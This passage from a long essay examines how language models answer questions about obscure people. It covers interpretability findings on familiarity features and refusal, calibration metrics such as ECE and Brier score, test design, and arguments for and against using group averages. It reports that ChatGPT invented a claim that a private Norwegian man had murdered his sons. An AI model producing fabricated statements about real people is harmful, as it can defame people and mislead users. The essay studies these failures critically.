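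The features are not reliable enough to show whether a particular answer was recalled or filled in. Ferrando and colleagues tested them on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The feature for unknown entities was active for 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, so it missed many songs that the models could hardly have learned about. The feature for known entities was active for 6% of the titles in Gemma and 13% in Llama.

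To test whether these features affect behavior, the researchers asked 100 questions about unknown entities while adding a feature's direction to the model's state, a method called steering. Adding the direction for unknown entities made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly every question. Removing this direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Adding the direction for known entities reduced refusals only slightly, and in Llama 3.1 8B it didn't reduce them at all.

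In one example, Gemma 2 2B had learned nothing correct about the basketball player Leo Barnhorst, but without steering it answered that he was born in Berlin. This looks like a fill-in, since Berlin would be a natural guess from a German-sounding surname. With moderate steering toward "unknown", the model answered that it had no access to such personal details.

### A default of "can't answer"

In a 2025 article on their website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers at Anthropic proposed how such signals might lead a model to decline to answer. They traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed plain text, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

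The tracing suggests that the model declines to answer by default in a chat. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, and a name also activates features for unfamiliar names. If the name is familiar, like Michael Jordan's, features for known entities suppress both groups and the model answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses them for Michael Batkin, so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, the model named an apparently random sport for him, in one case chess.

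This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The features for known entities were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name, and they partly suppressed the default refusal. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher.

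The paper was a plausible guess for someone known for deep learning, so the model seems to have filled it in from the prior for his field. The example also shows that a signal of familiarity with a person isn't enough to tell whether the model knows a particular fact about him. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports directions that indicate whether a model is about to recall a particular fact correctly, which would be closer to what a user needs.

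Anthropic's researchers chose examples in which their method worked, and some interventions did not go as expected. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions that worked also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers concluded they had found only part of the mechanism.

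### Does the model use the signal?

Later work has confirmed that many models have a familiarity signal, but it is less clear that they use it. Brzezinka tested 12 models from four families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3, on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and the 240 invented ones. In every family, a simple classifier trained on each model's state before it began to answer distinguished real names from invented ones. The earlier *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found the same for athletes, cities, writers and musicians in four models built for Polish.

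The signal was much less informative about how well known a real person was. Its average rank correlation with Wikipedia page views was between 0.28 and 0.57 in models trained on a lot of Polish text, but at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, a high score suggests that a name is real, but is little guide to how much the model has learned about the person.

Of the models whose behavior Brzezinka examined, only Gemma 4 12B declined questions without intervention. Qwen3 14B answered confidently throughout, even though its internal state contained evidence that it might not know, which supports the thesis's second claim. It was right only 16% of the time even for the most popular tenth of the entities.

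Brzezinka could control Gemma 4's abstention by steering it along a direction for familiarity. Steering one way raised refusals for well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and steering the other way lowered refusals for unknown entities from 73% to zero. But in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), the direction that best separated fake entities from real ones made refusal less likely and pushed the model toward a made-up answer. A direction that detects unfamiliar names may therefore fail to make a model abstain.

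Successful steering also doesn't prove that a model normally relies on the feature. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering makes the model decline to answer. But the original steering had added a vector about twice as large as the model's whole state, far more than any ordinary question would produce.

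Che and Li therefore used only values that occur naturally. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown entity into a similar question about a known one. If the feature normally caused abstention, the model should then have abstained about as often as it does for unknown entities. The copied value produced only a small fraction of the difference in abstention between known and unknown entities.

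Researchers also tested a broader direction, the average difference between the model's states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the "unknown" value had a strong effect, but removing it from questions about unknown entities had little. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it had a strong effect and copying it in had little. The model may spread the information over many features, so no single one matters much. For now, a familiarity feature is better evidence of whether a model recognizes a name than of why it gave or withheld an answer.

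### Where in the network the answer forms

Researchers can also test which part of the network an answer depends on. Saynova and colleagues did this with causal tracing. They added noise to the name to make the model less likely to give its original answer, then restored the original state at one token and one layer at a time. If restoring a state brought the answer back, that state was important for producing it.

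| Scenario | Where restoring the state helped most |
| --- | --- |
| Exact fact recall | middle layers, at the last token of the name |
| Guesswork | late layers, at the last token of the sentence |
| Generic language modeling | late layers, at the last token of the sentence |
| Heuristics recall | no single place |

When the model recalls a fact exactly, it seems to retrieve information about the person while processing the name, whereas when it guesses, it settles on an answer only just before producing it. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters showed broadly the same patterns as GPT-2 XL. The exception was stable answers from surface cues, where restoring any one state had little effect. A second analysis suggested that these answers also form in late layers at the end of the sentence.

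Research on other models fits parts of this account. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) found that the middle-layer state at the end of a name was enough to reconstruct the whole name for frequently mentioned names, but not for less common ones. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) disabled parts of Qwen2.5 7B that seemed to specialize in recall, most of them in early and middle layers. This reduced accuracy on recall questions by 15% and had little effect on reasoning. But they used only 60 questions and compared recall with reasoning, not with guessing. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a memorized answer became clearly distinguishable from a competing one only in the second half of the network, so late activity alone isn't a sign of a guess.

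Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, developed a test to classify individual wrong answers. They blocked the model's access to the subject's name and measured how much its probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that it relied on what the model had learned about the subject. An example would be answering that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has many ties to. They called the other errors unassociated.

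Unassociated errors are much easier to detect than associated ones. The researchers measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In Llama 3 8B, the methods they tried scored between 0.86 and 0.93 when the errors were unassociated, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when they were associated. For the least popular subjects, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors, 5% were correct and 1% were associated errors. Detection should therefore be easiest for obscure people, unless their names strongly predict the answer, as they did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

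These results complicate the thesis's first claim. If an answer changes little when the model can't access the name, it can't depend much on the type of name. The model may be filling in whatever usually follows "was born in", which is closer to using the most common value in the whole column. However, Cheang and colleagues' category is broad and includes answers that depend on the name only somewhat less than correct answers do. Swapping in names of different types would show how many of these errors change with the type of name.

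### From a detector to one answer

Saynova and colleagues trained a small network to recognize the four PRISM scenarios from causal tracing results. It was right 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. However, the examples of exact recall all concern fairly popular subjects, while the examples of heuristics all use invented names, so the network may partly have learned to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones.

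Even a good detector can be misleading when recall is rare. For Llama 2 7B, the network correctly labeled 87% of the recalled answers, but it also labeled 9% of the heuristic ones as recall. Given 1,000 answers about obscure people, 50 recalled and 950 from heuristics, it would label about 44 of the recalled answers and 87 of the others as recall. Only about a third of the answers with that label would be recalled.

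The same detector would do much better on celebrities, because most answers about them are recalled. If 900 of 1,000 answers were recalled and 100 came from heuristics, about 99% of the answers it labeled as recall would be labeled correctly. A detector's accuracy on well-known people is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it on a little-known surveyor.

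## How should calibration be measured on rarely documented entities?

A model that gives each of the 100 surveyors a 70% chance of having been born in A is perfectly calibrated, although it has learned nothing about any of them. A test that measures only calibration can't distinguish it from a model that has learned half of the birthplaces.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 60–70%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

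ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers.

The Brier score grades each forecast separately. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, introduced it for weather forecasts. If fᵢ is the forecast probability of an event, and oᵢ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

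Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when q equals p, so the best strategy is to report the true probability. A model that does this has an ECE of zero, but so does a model that ignores what it has learned about individuals and reports the group's share for everyone.

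In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − ō_k)²

Discrimination = (1/N) Σ n_k (ō_k − ō)²

Base uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Here n_k is the number of surveyors with forecast f_k, ō_k is the share of them born in A, and ō is the share of all 100 surveyors born in A. (Murphy's own terms were reliability, resolution and uncertainty.) The table compares three models that forecast whether each surveyor was born in A.

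| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Half recalled, 70% for the rest | 0 | 0.105 | 0.21 | 0.105 |
| 98% for everyone | 0.078 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.288 |

The model in the second row recalls 50 birthplaces. It assigns a 100% probability of being born in A to the 35 of those people who were born there and 0% to the other 15. Its calibration error is zero, like that of the model with no individual knowledge, but its Brier score is half as large.

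*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts aren't hard to produce if they needn't contain any information. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can remove miscalibration but can't improve discrimination. For example, a developer could change every 98% to 70%, but this wouldn't show which 30 surveyors come from somewhere else.

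In practice, a confidence score can be well calibrated but poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares ways of estimating how confident a model is in its answers to PopQA questions. On average across the instruction-tuned models, a score based on the model's attention had an ECE of only 0.05, so a tester who looked only at ECE would have picked it. But its AUROC was 0.61, which means it was only slightly better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The probability of the answer's words had a much worse ECE, 0.41, but an AUROC of 0.83. The method with the best Brier score, 0.15, had an ECE of 0.13.

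### Skill beyond the group average

A skill score measures how much a forecast improves on a baseline:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

The name-only baseline, which forecasts 70% for each of the 100 surveyors, scores 0.21. Skill relative to this baseline is 50% for the model that recalls half the birthplaces, 0% for the one that assigns 70% to everyone, and −37% for the one that assigns 98%.

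Weather forecasters usually use the overall base rate as the baseline, but it would be too easy to beat here. Suppose the test adds 100 surveyors with a second type of name, 20% of whom were born in A. The base rate is now 45%, and forecasting 45% for all 200 people gives a Brier score of 0.2475. A model that forecasts 70% for the first name type and 20% for the second scores 0.185. Its skill is 25% against the base rate but zero against the name-only baseline, because it has learned nothing about any individual.

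*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the first two parts of Murphy's formula are differences between the Brier scores of three forecasts: the original, a recalibrated version and a reference. The reference is normally the base rate, but testers can choose another. If they use the name-only baseline, the discrimination term measures how much information the model has about individuals beyond their group.

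The baseline for a skill score should come from records of real people with similar names. A model's answers about invented people can help detect fill-ins, but they may be overconfident. If the model gave every invented surveyor a 98% chance of coming from A, a baseline built from those answers would score 0.288 on the real surveyors. A model that used only the group's proportions would then appear to have a skill of 27%.

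Every model also has to be scored on the same event. Benchmarks often compare a model's confidence with whether its own answer was correct, so a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score. Scoring every model on the probability it gives to A avoids this. To score a forecast over all three countries, the tester can add the squared errors for A, B and C, which gives the name-only baseline a score of 0.46.

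### What averages hide

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, all with 90% confidence. It gets 95% of the 900 questions about well-known people right, but only 45% of the 100 about obscure people. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its expected calibration error is zero, even though it is overconfident by 45 percentage points about the obscure people. Badhe and colleagues note that public leaderboards rarely report separate results for rare entities.

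Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral 7B when about 5,000 people were born and estimated its confidence from how consistent its answers were. Confidence was close to accuracy overall, but further from it for people with fewer links from other Wikipedia pages. Calibration varied more by nationality. It was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

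Chen and colleagues measured these hidden differences with the grouping loss, the part of the Brier score that arises when answers with the same confidence have different chances of being correct. Ordinary recalibration doesn't remove it. On questions about who composed a song, recalibrating Mistral's stated confidence reduced the calibration loss from 0.95 to almost zero, but reduced the grouping loss only from 0.096 to 0.091. When they sorted the questions into eight groups and recalibrated each one separately, the grouping loss fell to 0.009.

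Averages can also hide errors about people who are atypical of their group. The table splits the three models' Brier scores by whether the surveyor was born in A.

| Forecast | 70 surveyors born in A | 30 born elsewhere | All 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% for everyone | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Half recalled, 70% for the rest | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.105 |
| 98% for everyone | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.288 |

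On typical surveyors, the overconfident model does best, even though it can't recall anyone's birthplace. A test set of mostly typical people would therefore reward overconfidence.

Splitting the results by typicality helps check recall but is misleading for checking calibration. Among the 30 surveyors born elsewhere, a 70% forecast for A looks 70 points overconfident, even though it is the best forecast anyone could make from the name type alone. Evaluators should check calibration within groups that a user could identify before knowing the answer, such as people who share a name type or an occupation.

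A model is multicalibrated when its confidence is accurate within each of many overlapping groups, as well as overall. Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested this on claims in biographies by two small models. They formed 77 groups from Wikidata attributes, such as sex, and pairs of attributes. For Llama 2 7B, after one standard recalibration method, the squared calibration error was 0.00022 overall but 0.058 in the worst group. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 1.5 and 24 percentage points. The worst of 77 estimates probably looks bad partly by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

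Liu and Wu then let the recalibration formula depend on group membership as well as confidence. This lowered the worst group's error to about 8 points, and the overall error also fell slightly.

Multicalibration still gives the weakest guarantee for the smallest groups. The definition that Liu and Wu use allows each group a squared error of up to α divided by the group's share of the data. If α is 0.0001, a group that makes up half the data can have a typical error of 1.4 percentage points, while one that makes up 1% can have an error of 10 points.

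Measuring the error also requires a large sample of people. To estimate an accuracy near 70% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a tester needs a sample of about 320. Ten name types, ten occupations and four levels of sparsity make 400 groups, so reaching that precision in each group would require almost 130,000 people.

Small groups tend to make a model's calibration look worse than it is and its discrimination look better. If a group contains ten people and the model correctly gives each a 70% chance, the measured ECE will average about 0.11 instead of zero, because ten people usually won't split exactly seven to three. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that calculating Murphy's parts from a sample makes recalibration look more promising than it is. In the extreme case, each person gets a slightly different forecast and therefore a separate bin.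 Every bin is then entirely "born in A" or entirely "born elsewhere", so the formula gives the model a perfect score for discrimination.

### Results by popularity

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, tested whether models' confidence falls for less popular items. Ravikumar gave four models a user's 30 most recent choices from a catalog and asked each model to recommend ten more items and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A recommendation counted as correct if the item was in the catalog. The table shows two models' results for toys on Amazon, grouped by the popularity of one item that each user had chosen and Ravikumar had held back.

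| Model | Popularity of the user's item | Recommendations in the catalog | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | higher | 52.1% | 0.342 | 0.371 |
| Mistral Large | lower | 28.2% | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | higher | 50.0% | 0.238 | 0.311 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | lower | 40.0% | 0.349 | 0.369 |

Both models' average confidence barely changed between the two groups. By Murphy's formula, Mistral's confidence also seems to have carried almost no information about which recommendations were real. In the less popular group, giving every item 87% confidence would produce the same gap between confidence and accuracy, and would score 0.548 (0.202 for base uncertainty plus 0.346 for miscalibration), almost exactly Mistral's score. Giving every item 28% would have scored about 0.20.

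Discarding the least confident recommendations therefore helped little, lowering the share of nonexistent items by at most 1.65 percentage points for any catalog and model.

The effect of popularity was much smaller for local businesses on Yelp, where Llama 3.3 70B had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) in the less popular group. Ravikumar also suspects that the models were rating how good a recommendation was, not whether the item existed. A tester should therefore ask for the probability of the exact event being scored.

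Even deciding which recommendations were real was difficult. A common title-matching method matched 93.8% of a sample of Amazon recommendations to the catalog, while a human checker matched 48.9%. Ravikumar instead used a language model for the matching, after comparing its matches with 201 human judgments.

Calibration can depend on how famous the answer is, not only on how famous the subject is. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% however famous the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least famous choices to 3% for the most famous. Part of that fall comes from the test design, because some versions deliberately used famous names as wrong options.

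*Beyond Questions* shows how differently models behave when an entity is rarely documented, though it doesn't measure their confidence. Models received the name of an entity and listed every fact they could about it. Another model then checked whether Wikipedia and other web pages supported each statement. The table gives the share that were supported.

| Statements in Wikidata | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
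| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than 20 | 75.7% | 51.2% | 51.1% |
| 20–49 | 74.5% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| 50 or more | 79.2% | 63.0% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 produced fewer of the known facts about less documented entities, but the facts it stated were almost as reliable. DeepSeek V3.2's answers became both less complete and less reliable. A correction for sparse documentation that works for one model may therefore be wrong for another. The benchmark excluded entities with fewer than ten Wikidata statements, so even the entities in its lowest band are far better documented than the surveyors.

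Comparisons by popularity are only fair if the questions are equally hard. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) used the same patterns to generate questions about well-known and little-known entities, such as why a person couldn't have voted for a particular president. GPT-5.1 got 60.5% right for the better-known half and 57.1% for the other half, while OpenAI's o3 got 68.5% and 67.9%. The gaps may be small partly because the questions require reasoning as well as recall.

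### An answer key with missing values

To score a birthplace forecast, a tester needs to know where the person was born. If the answers come from Wikidata, the test leaves out everyone who has no entry or whose entry lacks a birthplace, so it can't reveal the miscalibration that selective documentation causes.

Even documented entities have incomplete answer keys. In *Beyond Questions*, the web pages contradicted 11.5% of the models' statements, but for another 24.2% the checking model found neither support nor contradiction. These unresolved statements also lower the benchmark's precision score, although some are true. When the researchers submitted facts extracted from the web pages themselves, the checker confirmed only 56% of them, mostly because its search missed the relevant passage or the extracted facts were poor. The problem is probably worse for obscure entities, which fewer pages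 describe.

Manski's bounds can show how much depends on the missing answers. Suppose a model gives A as the birthplace of 100 surveyors, with 70% confidence each time, and a tester can find the birthplaces of only 60. If 42 of those 60 (70%) were born in A, the model looks perfectly calibrated. But depending on the other 40, its accuracy for all 100 could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, so it could be overconfident by up to 28 points or underconfident by up to 12.

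There are several ways to get answers without relying on Wikidata, and each leaves something out.

| Source | Main advantage | What it fails to represent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented entities, as in PhantomBench | there is no fact to recall | people with a true birthplace |
| People checking answers about themselves, as in MonperrusBench | they know facts that nobody has published | people who are dead, offline or unwilling to take part |
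| Archival records, such as old parish registers | they cover most people in a place, famous or not | people living today, and places whose records are lost |
| Facts newer than the training data | the model can't have memorized them | older facts, such as an adult's birthplace |

Invented entities can't show whether the 70% probability a model gives an answer is accurate, and some make better tests than others. The 100 invented entities in *Beyond Questions* include a "National Archive of Future Events", which is easy to recognize as invented, and an "iPhone 19 Pro", which may exist one day. GPT-5.4 stated facts about 22 of the 100, and Llama 4 Scout did so for about 91.

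Archival records are the most useful source for testing calibration because they can provide the true birthplaces of ordinary people. But if a genealogy website has put a register online, it may be in the training data. Badhe and colleagues also point out that some regions digitized their historical records late or unevenly, so the most accessible archives may come from places where models are already most accurate.

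A model can't have memorized facts newer than its training data, but testing on them brings back selection bias, since newly published facts about people tend to concern appointments, prizes and crimes. The distribution may also have changed since training, which would make a model look miscalibrated even if its forecasts were accurate at the time.

### A test with surveyors

A good test would draw people at random from a list compiled for reasons unrelated to fame, such as a historical licensing register that records every surveyor in a country, with birthplaces, and has never been online. Liu and Wu instead took 8,541 people from real Google searches and the Wikipedia articles that accompany them. Their sample better reflects whom users ask about, but it includes only people with Wikidata entries. A company with a sample of its users' questions could weight the people in the register to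 resemble those its users ask about.

The tester then groups people by how sparsely they are documented. If the training corpus is public, the tester can count mentions and use bands such as none, 1–15, 16–499 and at least 500, which follow Jung and Gonen's cutoffs for rare and common names. A count of zero needs a manual check. For a closed model, the tester needs a substitute for the mention count. Draetta and colleagues used the combination of few Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia page in only one of three languages. Hardly any surveyors will have 500 mentions, so the top band would need people from other occupations with the same types of name, and differences between that band and the others could then partly reflect occupation.

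The tester should also vary how strongly the name predicts the birthplace, for example by choosing name types whose most common birthplace accounts for about 40%, 70% and 95% of the people with those names. With four levels of sparsity, this makes 12 groups, or about 3,800 people at 320 per group.

If 95% of a group comes from A, a random sample of 320 people would include only about 16 from elsewhere. The tester can include more of them to measure recall, but must then weight the results to match the true proportions. If they made up half the sample, an accurate forecast of 95% would look overconfident by 45 points without this weighting.

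The test should ask the same questions, in the same words, about each person. It could ask for a birthplace, which the name predicts well, an employer, which it predicts weakly, and a birthday, which it hardly predicts at all. In one conversation, the tester would ask as an ordinary user would, to see whether the model answers without expressing doubt. In another, the tester would ask for the probability that the person was born in each possible country. Including some invented names would show how often the model answers when it has nothing to recall.

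The tester can calculate the name-only baseline from people in the register who aren't in the test. For each group, the tester would report the Brier score, the skill against this baseline, the calibration error and the number of people. The tester would also report results for typical and atypical people separately to check for recall.

Evaluators should decide in advance how to score abstentions, since a model can improve its apparent accuracy by answering only easy questions. In *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 listed no facts for 32 of 100 people, so its 82% precision on people covers only the other 68. In Chen and colleagues' study, Mixtral refused to give birth dates for privacy reasons, so it had no calibration score for them. One solution is to replace each abstention with the baseline's forecast, which neither adds nor subtracts skill, and to report how often the model answered.

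A model can have a low answer rate even if it judges its own knowledge well. If it would get a share p of all questions right, it can answer at most p/τ of them with an accuracy of τ, however good its confidence is. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) applies this limit to questions about very rare diseases. Small models could answer at most 1.5–9.2% of them with 50% accuracy. Their stated confidence also barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.57 for the two smallest models, compared with 0.91 for a model with 32 billion parameters.

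Finally, every score needs a confidence interval. Several answers about one person aren't independent, so the tester should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling people rather than individual answers, as Ravikumar did with users. With 320 people in a 70% group, the test could detect recall of just 5% of the birthplaces. A model that recalled those and forecast 70% for everyone else would beat the baseline's Brier score by about 0.011, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.007.

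## What should a model say when a group average is all it has?

Suppose a model has accurately learned the surveyors' 70/20/10 split but nothing about any of the 100 individuals. When a user asks where one of them was born, the model still has to produce some response. Statisticians have good reasons for relying on the group average, while many philosophers and lawyers object to treating it as a fact about a person.

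### The case for using the group

Suppose the surveyors in a country have an average age of 40, with a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10 years). A web page gives one surveyor's age as 60, and the ages on such pages have an error variance of 25 (a standard deviation of 5 years). If ages and errors both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is a weighted average of the report and the group mean:

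Weight on the report = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

Estimate = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the report toward the group mean. It works because surveyors in their fifties outnumber those in their sixties, so a report of 60 is more likely to be too high than too low. The estimate of 56 has a standard deviation of about 4.5 years, which is smaller than that of the report alone. Without a report, the estimate is the group mean of 40, and its standard deviation is the group's, 10 years.

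Charles Stein proved in 1956 that combining data in this way can help even when the quantities are unrelated. When someone estimates three or more averages at once, pulling them all toward a common point can reduce the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris illustrated this in 1977 with 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times in the 1970 season. The players' early averages predicted their averages for the rest of the season with a total squared error of 0.077. Shrinking those early averages toward the mean of all 18 reduced the error to 0.022.

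So it is reasonable for a model to rely on the group, but it shouldn't state "40" or "A" as if it were a recorded fact, because that hides how much the group varies and where the answer came from.

Stein's result is about total error, but shrinkage makes the estimates worse for some people. In the example, the expected squared error for a surveyor whose true age is d years from the average of 40 is 0.04d² + 16, compared with 25 for the report alone. Shrinkage therefore lowers the expected error for surveyors within 15 years of the average and raises it for the rest, about 13% of the group. Efron and Morris also studied a compromise that caps how far shrinkage can move any one estimate.

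### The case against

In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. If the organizer sues a random spectator, there is a 50.1% chance that this person didn't pay. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not, yet few people think the organizer should win.

Philosophers have tried to explain what group figures lack as evidence about an individual. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that such evidence needs a suitable causal connection to the fact in question. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a test called sensitivity, which evidence passes if it would have been different had the fact been different. The rodeo figures fail this test because they would be the same even if this spectator had paid.

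A fill-in also fails this test, because the model would still answer "A" if the surveyor had the same name and occupation but had been born in B. A recalled answer normally passes, because the page the model learned from would then have listed B as the birthplace.

Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence ultimately depends on generalizations. We trust an eyewitness, for example, because people in that position are usually right. A critic can answer that an eyewitness's report, unlike a group average, still depends on what happened in that case. A defender of using group averages might reply that a genealogist choosing which archive to search needs only good odds, while a court needs more than that to hold someone liable.

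The two sides also disagree about who bears the errors. In 1972 the economist Edmund Phelps described how an employer who can't observe applicants' ability might use the shrinkage formula to combine each applicant's test score with their group's average. With the numbers above, an applicant who scores 60 gets an estimate of 56 if the group's average is 40, but 58 if it is 50. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It reduces the employer's average error, but it can treat two people with the same score differently because of how others in their groups scored.

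Defenders of using the group average can point out that ignoring it would produce more errors overall. But all the errors concern the 30 surveyors born outside A, who gain nothing from the 70 correct answers about other people. Both arguments have force, and they conflict more over what someone may do with a model's answer than over what the model may say. The evidence supports the claim that most surveyors with such names were born in A, but a model needs more evidence to say that a particular surveyor was.

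### A false murder conviction

Some false statements do serious harm. In March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy organization in Vienna, filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a Norwegian man who is not a public figure and has never been charged with a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, and tried to kill a third. It added that the boys' bodies had been found in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim, and that he was serving 21 years in prison.

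The crimes were invented, but the man is from Trondheim and has three sons. noyb adds that the age gap in the story was close to the real one.

The answer fits the prior for Norwegians who appear in the training data but aren't famous better than the prior for Norwegian men, hardly any of whom have murdered their children. Newspapers often write about private people because of a crime or an accident, so a model could associate an unfamiliar name with such stories. This would be the same problem as with the athletes earlier, with crime reports in place of sports pages. Once ChatGPT had begun such a story, it could have filled in typical details, such as a shocked community and Norway's maximum sentence.

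The accurate details are hard to explain this way. Trondheim is a natural guess because it is one of Norway's largest cities, but only about 4% of Norwegians live there, and most fathers don't have exactly three sons. A model that guessed both from the name would rarely be right. However, people have asked ChatGPT about themselves many times, so some of its guesses will match by chance, and this case became known because it was so striking. Alternatively, the model may have learned something true about the man and invented the rest.

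Confusion with a real murderer seems less likely. noyb looked for a serious offender with a similar name and found nothing substantial, according to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT faces legal complaint after a user inputted their own name*. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* contrasts the case with that of a court reporter whom ChatGPT described as a criminal, apparently because it confused him with the people he wrote about.

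The name-only baseline could help show whether the murder story was a fill-in. If the same version of ChatGPT had also described many invented Norwegians as criminals, a fill-in would be the best explanation. Without such a test, the case is strong evidence that a model can invent damaging claims about a private person, but only weak evidence for the imputation thesis.

The right remedy depends on why the model produced the false story. noyb has asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust the model. *AI hallucinations* (noyb, 2025) also warns that the false information may remain inside the model. But if the model filled in the story from what it had learned about other people, the weights may contain no false record about this man to delete, and removing his name from the training data might change nothing. OpenAI would instead have to change how the model responds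 to unfamiliar names in general.

The case was still pending on November 24, 2026, according to noyb's case page. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over as the lead authority, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real influence over the model. noyb claims that OpenAI broke the requirement in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that personal data be accurate. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, raises the prior question of whether an invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data at all.

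### Four replies about a surveyor

For a less dangerous question, such as the surveyor's birthplace, a model has at least four options.

| Reply | What it gives the user | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A." | the best single guess | wrong for 30 of the 100 surveyors, without warning |
| "I don't know." | a warning that the model has no fact to report | leaves out what the model knows about the group |
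| "70% A, 20% B, 10% C." | the odds | can look like an assessment of this particular person |
| "I have no information about this person. About 70% of documented surveyors with similar names were born in A." | the odds and where they come from | longer, and still liable to encourage stereotypes |

An honest "I don't know" can leave the user worse informed than a guess would. Suppose the user can't infer anything from the name and treats the three countries as equally likely. Their one-in-three forecast for A has a Brier score of 0.34 on these surveyors, where lower is better. A user who takes a flat "A" as 98% certain scores 0.29, and one who believes the true odds scores 0.21. A user who can already guess the name's origin loses less by hearing "I don't know".

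A bare distribution can also lead a reader to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a genealogist has already concluded from the surveyor's name that the chance of A is 70%. The model also gives 70%, and the genealogist treats this as independent evidence. Combining the two would raise the estimate to 84% (0.49 / 0.58), although the model relied on the same name. The fourth reply prevents this mistake by stating the source.

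The fourth reply also specifies "documented surveyors", because undocumented ones may have a different split. This kind of reply works best when knowing the group helps narrow down the answer. A model asked for a stranger's birthday could list 365 nearly equal probabilities, but the user would learn no more than from "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues similarly note that offering a date with a certainty of 1/365 would sound unnatural.

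A general disclaimer can't replace a label on the particular answer. ChatGPT's interface displays a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the same notice appears under both recalled facts and details filled in from a group average, so it doesn't help users tell them apart.

### How sure is sure enough?

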